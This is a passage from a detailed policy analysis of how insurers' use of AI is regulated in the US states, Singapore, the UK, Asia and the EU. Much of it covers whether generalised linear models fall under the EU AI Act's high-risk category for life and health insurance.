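The supplement treats generalised linear models (GLMs) as a form of machine learning, and insurers have to count them in a separate column. This is hard to reconcile with Noordhoek's recommendation to define AI in a way that excludes ordinary statistical software. A lobbyist for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies has asked the working group whether predictive and rules-based models belong in the supplement. There is a good argument for including them, however, based on Noordhoek's own concerns. Asking about both older and newer methods is closer to technology neutrality. If examiners asked only about newer methods, an insurer could avoid the questions by going back to a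 GLM, which is the kind of distortion he fears from AI laws.

### A model law, vendors and the federal government

The NAIC has not given up the idea of a model law, but it has made little visible progress. According to McDermott's *Update on NAIC’s Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers*, it asked in May 2025 whether the states needed uniform statutory requirements and, if so, how these should deal with governance, transparency and accountability. It received 33 written responses, and 15 organisations gave their views at a meeting that August. The working group discussed next steps on 29 September 2025, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025). Its meetings in June, July and August 2026 were about the supplement and AI governance.

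Regulation of vendors, over which insurance supervisors usually have no direct authority, has advanced further. In July 2026 the NAIC (2026) published a draft that would require vendors of pricing and underwriting models for property and casualty insurance, such as car and home insurance, to register with regulators, answer their questions within set times and disclose which insurers had bought their products. An earlier draft drew 23 comment letters, many of them against compulsory registration, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). The American Council of Life Insurers, or ACLI (2026), argued that the Model Bulletin already gives useful guidance on vendors. But the bulletin is addressed to insurers. It can tell them to get information from vendors by contract, but small insurers may be less able to do this than large ones.

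President Trump has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress has so far been unwilling to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Levy reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (2026) that six months after the order, more states were regulating AI while Congress had stalled.

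The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also gives state insurance law some protection that other state law lacks. A federal statute generally does not override state insurance law unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal ban on state AI laws might therefore leave Colorado's insurance rules and the bulletins in force, though Congress could explicitly include insurance in the ban.

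### Colorado's law on outside data

Noordhoek describes Colorado's SB 21-169, which the state enacted in 2021, as a ban on data that has no causal link to risk. The statute is about something else. It deals with "external consumer data", meaning data from outside the insurer's traditional underwriting, such as credit scores or shopping habits, and with models that use such data. An insurer breaks the law if three things are true:

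- the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sex or disability
- its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group
- the negative outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

Suppose a life insurer buys a score based on shopping habits, and the score leads it to refuse 12% of applicants from one ethnic group and 8% from another. If the difference in mortality between the groups is large enough to account for the gap, the insurer can keep the score even if it can't explain why shopping habits predict death. Under a causal test, it would have to drop the score. An insurer can still break the rules when its data has a sound causal link, if it charges a protected group more than the link justifies.

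The mistake makes Colorado's law, the report's main example of a detailed insurance law on AI, look stricter than it is. It also obscures how much the law has in common with outcome testing, which Noordhoek favours. The statute comes close to causal language in one place, where it exempts medical, occupational and similar personal information with a direct relationship to mortality or illness. But that exemption does not ban the use of other information.

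SB 21-169 left the details to Colorado's insurance commissioner. The first rules took effect in November 2023 and applied to life insurers. They require a governance framework with board oversight, an inventory of outside data and models, a description of any testing for unfair discrimination, and regular reports to the state. Since 15 October 2025, the rules have also covered health plans and insurers of private cars.

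The harder part is the numerical test, which Colorado published in draft for life insurance in September 2023. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then use regression to compare approval rates and premiums between racial groups, controlling for factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would lead to further tests to find the variables responsible. Colorado had not adopted this draft when it extended the governance rules two years later.

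The result of such a rule can depend on whether its threshold applies to the gap in approval rates or the ratio of refusal rates. If an insurer approves 90% of applicants from one group and 86% from another, the gap is 4 points and the insurer passes, although it refuses applicants from the second group 40% more often. A threshold for the ratio of refusal rates would flag this insurer, but it would also flag many trivial gaps where an insurer refuses very few applicants.

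Colorado now has a cross-sector AI law too, SB 26-189. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told the NAIC's working group that the law requires companies to designate a trained person with authority to override consequential automated decisions. This should help customers who can't find anyone able to correct an obvious mistake.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks and insurers, published 14 principles for AI in finance in November 2018, under the headings of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. One is that AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the company can justify this. MAS then worked with banks, insurers and technology companies on Veritas, a project to turn the principles into procedures. Its free software toolkit includes calculations of how a model's error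 rates differ between groups. The company still has to choose a measure of fairness, and common measures can conflict when groups have different underlying risks.

Noordhoek reports that inspections in Singapore showed good uptake of the principles. This is some evidence that voluntary guidance can work, at least where companies expect the supervisor to inspect them. It is not strong evidence about fairness, because inspectors can check for committees and policies much more easily than for discriminatory prices. MAS's later review of AI risk management, published in December 2024, covered only banks.

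In November 2025 MAS began consulting on guidelines for how all financial institutions manage the risks of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Companies would have to keep an inventory of their AI, assess the risk of each use, and apply controls from development to retirement. The consultation ran until 31 January 2026, and MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after the final version is issued. The guidelines would not have the force of law, and companies could still match their controls to the risk. But the guidelines are far more detailed than the 2018 principles, which MAS evidently considered insufficient on their own.

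### The United Kingdom

In October 2022, UK regulators published a discussion paper asking whether existing rules were enough for AI in finance. Many respondents saw little use in a new regulatory definition of AI. In July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's principles-based Consumer Duty came into force for products on sale. It requires financial companies to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and offer fair value, whatever technology they use.

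The UK combines such principles with specific bans. Since January 2022, it has banned car and home insurers from quoting existing customers a higher renewal price than they would offer an equivalent new customer. The ban applies whether an insurer uses a machine-learning model or a clerk to identify customers who are unlikely to switch, so it is technology-neutral, but it is also quite prescriptive. Noordhoek's arguments for technology-neutral rules and for principles are therefore separate, and a regulator can accept one without the other.

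In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers to serious harm. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a company is responsible when AI causes harm. Guidance on existing rules is a milder request than a new AI law, but insurers need to know what a principle requires of a pricing model before they can follow it.

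### China, Japan and Australia

China regulates particular uses of AI across industries. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms prohibit unreasonable price differences based on consumers' preferences or transaction habits, and its data protection law has a similar rule for automated decisions. Either rule could affect an insurer that charges loyal customers more. Later measures, such as the labelling rules of September 2025, are mostly about AI-generated content and have little to do with underwriting.

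Japan relied on existing law and voluntary guidelines in 2023. Its 2025 AI act promotes AI research and use and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but contains no penalties. Also in 2025, the country's financial regulator published a discussion paper encouraging companies to use AI. Japan now has a cross-sector AI law, but it has added few new requirements for insurers.

Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing law instead. ASIC, the securities regulator, reviewed 23 financial companies, including insurers, and reported in October 2024 that nearly half had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias in their use of AI.

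### Are principles enough?

If Noordhoek means that principles are a sufficient legal basis for regulating insurers' AI, he has a decent case. The NAIC, MAS and the Financial Conduct Authority have had several years to ask for a separate AI law for insurance, and have continued to build on existing law. New York's guidance and the UK's study of car insurance prices and ethnicity show that a regulator can ask hard questions under general powers.

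There is much weaker evidence that insurers will do the necessary work once a regulator has stated the principles. ASIC's review suggests they may not, though it covered more than insurance. In the US, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement by spring 2025, when 24 jurisdictions had adopted the bulletin. That could mean that insurers were behaving well or that nobody had checked.

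In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, told the NAIC's working group that when he asks insurers about AI governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Most of this comes up in conversation, and he has seen little documentation. According to the minutes from the NAIC (2026), he wants insurers to be able to show a case in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process. AM Best does not collect this information systematically, so his account is an informed impression. He also thought that regulators were moving from principles towards implementation and examination.

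California is at an earlier stage of the same process. In November 2026, four years after issuing its bulletin on racial bias, the state's insurance department began surveying insurers with some fairly basic questions about their AI use. A public workshop was set for 15 December, and answers were due on 30 December. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the department will use the results to decide whether more safeguards are needed.

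### Should jurisdictions align their rules?

Noordhoek also wants jurisdictions to keep their approaches coherent. The main attempt at this so far is the *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body with members from more than 200 jurisdictions. The paper is meant to help supervisors apply the association's existing Insurance Core Principles to AI consistently. The law firm CMS (2025) summarises it as covering risk-based supervision, governance, robustness, transparency and fairness. It proposes no new standards at this stage, according to Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025).

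Jurisdictions can agree fairly easily on principles such as fairness and good governance, because hardly anyone opposes them. Agreement becomes difficult once a supervisor wants to test a particular model. An insurer in Colorado can estimate customers' race from names and addresses, but data protection law would make that difficult in Germany. Many US insurers can price by sex, which EU law prohibits. A common test for discrimination would need common rules on which differences are unlawful and which data insurers may use to find them. Insurance supervisors have no power to change most of those rules.

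Documentation is a more promising place to start. A vendor that sells the same pricing model in ten countries could describe the model's purpose, data, limitations and test results once, and every supervisor could use the description. This would still require some agreement on what counts as a model, which regulators and insurers don't yet have, as the NAIC's inclusion of GLMs shows.

Aligning rules too soon also has a drawback, since nobody knows which rules work best. Colorado extended its rules to car insurers in October 2025, while most neighbouring states had no comparable rules. Many US states require car insurers to file their rates, so researchers could compare how prices, refusals and the use of new models change on either side of Colorado's border. They could not make that comparison if every state had adopted the same rule on the same day.

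## The dispute over classing AI for life and health insurance as high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act imposes few duties on most uses of AI in insurance. The main exception is AI that assesses individuals' risk or sets their premiums in life and health insurance, which the Act classes as high-risk. EIOPA and the industry opposed this classification while legislators were drafting the Act. They now argue mostly about which models the category covers.

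### How insurance got onto the list

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, included credit scoring but not insurance. That November, the member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, added insurance in a compromise draft. Their wording covered premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment in every type of insurance.

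In July 2022, EIOPA's chairperson, Petra Hielkema, argued in *EIOPA letter to co-legislators on the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the high-risk list should not include insurance uses "at this stage". She said a full impact assessment could later consider whether any of them belonged there. Noordhoek quotes EIOPA's Julian Arevalo arguing against listing insurance, but the quotation sounds more final than the letter, which did not rule out a high-risk category for insurance.

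Hielkema also conceded that AI was not in wide use when the EU adopted Solvency II and the Insurance Distribution Directive, so those laws did not take AI's specific features into account. This counts against the view that existing law is enough, although she proposed addressing the problem through guidance from EIOPA rather than the AI Act.

If legislators did list AI in insurance as high-risk, she wanted them to focus on individuals instead of companies, on the types of insurance that matter for fundamental rights, and on a narrow definition of claims management. They did most of this. The Council's position of December 2022 covered only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and left out claims. Parliament's position of June 2023 covered decisions on whether people are eligible for such insurance. The final Act of 2024 uses the Council's formula, in point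 5(c) of Annex III. EIOPA failed to keep insurance off the list, but the entry is close to its fallback position.

Noordhoek's report came out while the Council and Parliament were still negotiating the AI Act. The supervisors and industry representatives he interviewed did not consider any use of AI in insurance high-risk. He says that assessing systems before they go on the market is unsuitable for a sector that is already heavily regulated.

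### What the high-risk category requires

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both.

A provider must manage the system's risks, check the training data for likely biases, document the system, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before the system goes into use, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For insurance, the provider does this itself, then signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Fines for breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

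Noordhoek's objection to pre-market assessment is weaker than it sounds because no outside body has to approve the model, though the paperwork may still be considerable. Hielkema had warned that a separate quality management system would duplicate Solvency II. The final Act largely avoids this, because an insurer that follows the EU's governance rules for insurers automatically meets most of the quality management requirements.

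Deployers in life and health insurance must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. A health insurer, for example, would have to describe where in its underwriting it uses the model, for how long and how often, which groups of people the model affects, how it might harm them, who oversees it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain. The insurer would then have to notify the supervisor of the results. The duty does not limit how far refusals or prices may differ between groups.

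Two other provisions fill gaps in the older laws. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask the insurer to explain the AI system's role in it, which would help an applicant who can't tell whether a high quote is a mistake. Under strict conditions, providers of high-risk systems may also use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Data protection law has made it difficult for insurers to use such data to test their models for indirect discrimination.

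### Is insurance risky enough?

Recital 58 of the Act gives the reasons for listing life and health insurance. As the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarises them, a badly designed or badly used system can seriously affect a person's livelihood, infringe their fundamental rights, and lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, and Finance Watch, a non-profit that campaigns on financial regulation, supported listing them as high-risk.

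Exclusion is probably the best of the three arguments usually given for the high-risk classification. A lender may require life insurance before it grants a mortgage, so a family that can't get cover may not be able to buy a home. If a parent dies uninsured, the family may lose most of its income. The second argument is about health data. Life and health insurers ask about illnesses and family history, which are sensitive and which applicants mostly can't change. The third argument, the effect on livelihood, is hard to separate from exclusion, but it also covers people who can barely afford the insurance they get.

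The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also argues more generally that existing legislation offers some protection but is "insufficient" for the specific problems of AI. It can be difficult to find out why a system made a decision, and therefore whether it treated someone unfairly.

None of this shows that AI has made life or health underwriting in Europe less fair. Legislators added insurance without waiting for the impact assessment that EIOPA wanted. The best European evidence on price differences between ethnic groups concerns car insurance in the UK, and the best-known lawsuits over algorithmic refusals concern health claims in the US. Point 5(c) covers neither car insurance nor claims. The legislators' choice is defensible because mistakes in life and health underwriting could do the most damage, although the most damage measured so far is elsewhere.

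Both sides accept that stricter rules should apply to riskier uses, but they disagree about how risky AI in insurance is and who should supervise it. They are closer on supervision than the debate suggests, since the Act makes financial supervisors responsible by default for high-risk systems that financial companies use in their regulated services. EIOPA was still not satisfied in April 2026, when it sent the EU institutions a letter that, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody (2026), raised questions about supervisory responsibilities and pointed to overlaps with insurance law.

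### Is a generalised linear model an AI system?

Point 5(c) covers the GLMs that insurers have used for decades only if they count as AI systems. Suppose a life insurer uses a GLM to predict an applicant's chance of dying within a year from age, smoking and medical history. An actuary chooses the factors, an algorithm estimates their coefficients from past deaths, and the coefficients then stay fixed until the next update. The table compares this GLM with a boosted model that makes the same prediction.

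| Text | Main test for AI | The GLM | The boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Software built with listed techniques, including statistical approaches | AI | AI |
| Parliament's draft, May 2023 | A machine-based system with some autonomy that produces outputs such as predictions | Probably AI | AI |
| Noordhoek's report, September 2023 | Self-learning | Depends on the meaning of "learning" | Depends on the meaning of "learning" |
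| Final Act, 2024 | Infers from its input how to produce outputs | Unclear | AI |
| Commission guidelines, February 2025 | Inference that goes beyond basic data processing | Probably not AI if it is a logistic regression, otherwise unclear | AI |
| Draft guidelines, May 2026 | Refer back to the Act and the 2025 guidelines | Still unclear | AI |

Neither model would have been high-risk under the 2021 proposal, because insurance was not on its list of high-risk uses. Under the final Act, the boosted model is high-risk, and so is the GLM if it counts as AI.

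Noordhoek's self-learning test would not separate a GLM from a boosted model. If "self-learning" means that an algorithm estimates the model from data, both qualify. If it means that the model keeps changing while in use, neither does, because an insurer can freeze a boosted model between updates just as it freezes a GLM. In her 2022 letter, Hielkema wanted a definition that left out GLMs but included supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known outcomes. This has a similar problem, because fitting a GLM to past deaths is a standard example of supervised learning.

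Under the final definition, which the European Commission quotes in its 2026 draft guidelines, an AI system runs on a machine, has at least some autonomy, may adapt once in use, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12 requires inference to go beyond basic data processing, for instance through learning, reasoning or modelling. A GLM is a model, and an algorithm learns its coefficients, so a literal reader could easily count it as an AI system.

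The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, by contrast, suggest, though not clearly, that generalised linear models (GLMs) fall outside the definition of an AI system. The Actuarial Association of Europe, or AAE (2026), reads them as excluding GLMs. The German Association of Actuaries, or DAV (2026), is more cautious, noting that the guidelines list linear and logistic regression as methods that may fall outside the definition but do not extend this to GLMs in general. It adds that the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. The DAV's reading seems more accurate, since actuaries and EIOPA would have little need to ask for an exemption if GLMs were already clearly outside the definition.

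Because the guidelines name only some GLMs, two insurers could charge almost identical premiums even though only one of them could point to an example in the guidelines. Logistic regression is a GLM in which each factor multiplies the odds of death, while in a GLM with a logarithmic link each factor multiplies the probability. Suppose a non-smoker has a 0.2% chance of dying within the year, and smoking doubles the odds in the logistic model and the probability in the logarithmic one. A smoker's chance is then 0.399% in the logistic model and 0.4% in the logarithmic one.

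### The German actuaries' argument

The German Association of Actuaries (DAV) checks generalized linear models (GLMs) against each element of the AI Act's definition of an AI system and concludes that they lack autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. Its reasons are that experts specify the equation, the model does not change itself in use, and anyone can reproduce and explain its outputs.

The point about adaptiveness is weak, because the Act says a system "may" adapt after deployment, not that it must. The same reasoning would exclude a boosted model that isn't updated after deployment. Explainability is a better reason to treat GLMs leniently, but it isn't part of the Act's definition of AI. DAV's stronger argument is that a GLM can take only a limited set of shapes, which people choose in advance. But the data still determine the coefficients, and a postcode coefficient can act as a proxy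 for ethnic origin even in a model that everyone understands.

The association illustrates its case with car insurance and invented data. In its GLM, each extra year of age lowers the logarithm of expected claims by 0.025, so a driver ten years older has about 22% fewer expected claims, other things being equal. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, produces a more irregular pattern from the same data, and nobody can read the effect of age from its equation. The example fairly illustrates the difference between the methods, but neither model would be classed as high-risk, because point 5(c) does not cover car insurance, however complex the model is.

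DAV also warns that if GLMs and complex models face similar requirements, insurers will have less reason to choose GLMs, which are more transparent. This is roughly the reverse of Noordhoek's worry that rules for AI alone would push insurers back to cruder models. DAV probably overstates the effect, since a GLM would still be much easier to document and explain. But exempting GLMs would move the Act further from technology neutrality, and insurers would lose the Act's permission to use sensitive data to test those models for bias.

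### EIOPA's request for an exemption

By 2026 EIOPA had stopped asking legislators to keep insurance off the list. In a letter of 13 April, which AAE supported, it proposed excluding GLMs and generalised additive models (GAMs) from the high-risk category when people supervise them. A GAM extends a GLM by letting the effect of a factor such as age follow a smooth curve. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026) reports EIOPA's reasoning that GLMs, in use since the 1980s, are not autonomous.

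Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the February deadline. The draft does not include the exemption EIOPA sought. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's intended purpose is high-risk, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and does not exempt systems that have it.

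Systems with minor roles, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, are exempt from the high-risk class unless they profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their health. A model that prices an individual's life insurance almost certainly profiles that person.

One of the draft's examples, an AI system that reviews life insurance applications, has added to actuaries' worries because it relies on mortality tables, which give the probability of death at each age. But the system in the example is already assumed to be AI, so the example doesn't imply that looking up a number in a table counts as AI. The Commission could have avoided the confusion by adding an example of a conventional pricing process that falls outside the Act.

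On 10 July EIOPA followed up with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), this time addressed to the Commission.

### What the European actuaries want

The AAE's 14 July reply, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), supports EIOPA's exemption but does not ask the Commission to remove insurance from the high-risk list. The association represents more than 29,000 actuaries and says its advice is independent of industry interests, though many actuaries work for insurers.

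AAE wants the Act to go further on some points. The draft guidelines leave claims management out of point 5(c), and AAE objects that a refused claim can hurt someone as much as a refused application. It suggests that the Commission consider adding automated claims decisions that materially affect promised benefits, and fraud detection that could place people on a shared industry blacklist. An algorithm like the one disputed at UnitedHealth would then be much closer to the high-risk category.

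AAE also criticises the boundary between types of insurance. The draft covers accident and sickness insurance, private long-term care insurance and personal pensions, but not car or home insurance. A model that prices cover for a driver's injuries therefore seems to be high-risk if the insurer sells that cover as a separate accident policy, but not if it includes the cover in a car policy. AAE would classify models by the risk they assess instead of the product's label. The trade body PensionsEurope (2026) objects more simply that point 5(c) does not mention pensions and that guidelines cannot add them.

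AAE also wants the Commission to confirm that using machine learning for one step does not automatically make a whole pricing process high-risk. For example, an insurer might use machine learning to sort past claims into risk groups and then price each group with a GLM. The request is reasonable if actuaries use the groups only as background for their own analysis. But if the machine-learning model assigns each new applicant to a group that determines the premium, it is assessing that person's risk, and exempting the process would give insurers an easy way around the rules.

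AAE also proposes that approval by an insurer's actuarial function, which Solvency II already requires, should count as human oversight. Actuaries can compare groups of customers, which an employee who checks single applications cannot do. But Solvency II gives the actuarial function tasks such as checking the insurer's reserves and giving an opinion on its underwriting policy, so testing for discrimination would have to be added explicitly.

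The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. There was no sign of final guidelines by early December 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### The rest of insurance and EIOPA's Opinion

Car insurers' use of AI is still supervised, even though their models fall outside point 5(c). In August 2025 EIOPA published an Opinion on how national supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. It covers fairness, data, documentation, explanations, human oversight and accuracy, much the same subjects as the Act's high-risk requirements. Funds Europe reports that EIOPA describes its approach as "risk-based and proportionate".

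EIOPA favours proportionality, meaning that an insurer should do more to control a model that could seriously harm many customers than one that sorts incoming emails. This is different from Noordhoek's preference for principles-based regulation. Either detailed rules or broad principles can be proportionate if they require more for riskier models. A broad principle can be disproportionate, for example, if a supervisor demands the same evidence for every model.

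A boosted model for car insurance is a typical example of what the Opinion covers. The insurer's supervisor can ask for documentation and evidence of fair treatment under Solvency II and the Insurance Distribution Directive, but the insurer does not have to complete a conformity assessment or a fundamental rights impact assessment. Noordhoek would presumably have liked the same arrangement for life insurance.

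The industry federation Insurance Europe (2025) nevertheless feared that supervisors would treat the expectations in EIOPA's draft Opinion as binding obligations, even though EIOPA did not mean to create new requirements. This is a difficulty with relying on existing law, because when a supervisor explains what a broad principle requires, companies may regard the explanation as a new rule.

### The Digital Omnibus

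The high-risk duties for insurance were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Negotiators agreed to the delay on 7 May 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

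Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards matter a great deal to companies that assess themselves. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only one standard, on quality management. This supports part of the industry's complaint, since it is hard to prepare for an assessment when most of the detailed criteria are missing.

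The Omnibus left life and health insurance on the list. It also evidently did not include the exemption for GLMs, because EIOPA and the actuaries were still asking for one in July. Insurance Europe had wanted legislators to drop the fundamental rights impact assessment for insurers. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus did not drop it, and there is no sign that the final regulation did. Insurers have a point about duplication, since data protection law already requires impact assessments for many of the same models. The Act reduces some of this duplication by letting them build on the assessment they have already done.

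The 16-month delay may have longer-lasting effects. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk systems that financial companies already use when the duties start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A life insurer that introduces a boosted model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor introducing the same model a month later would have to meet them all. Insurers regularly re-estimate their models on new data, and AAE has asked the Commission to confirm that such routine updates do not in themselves change a model's classification. If they don't count as significant design changes either, some older models could stay outside the high-risk rules for many years.
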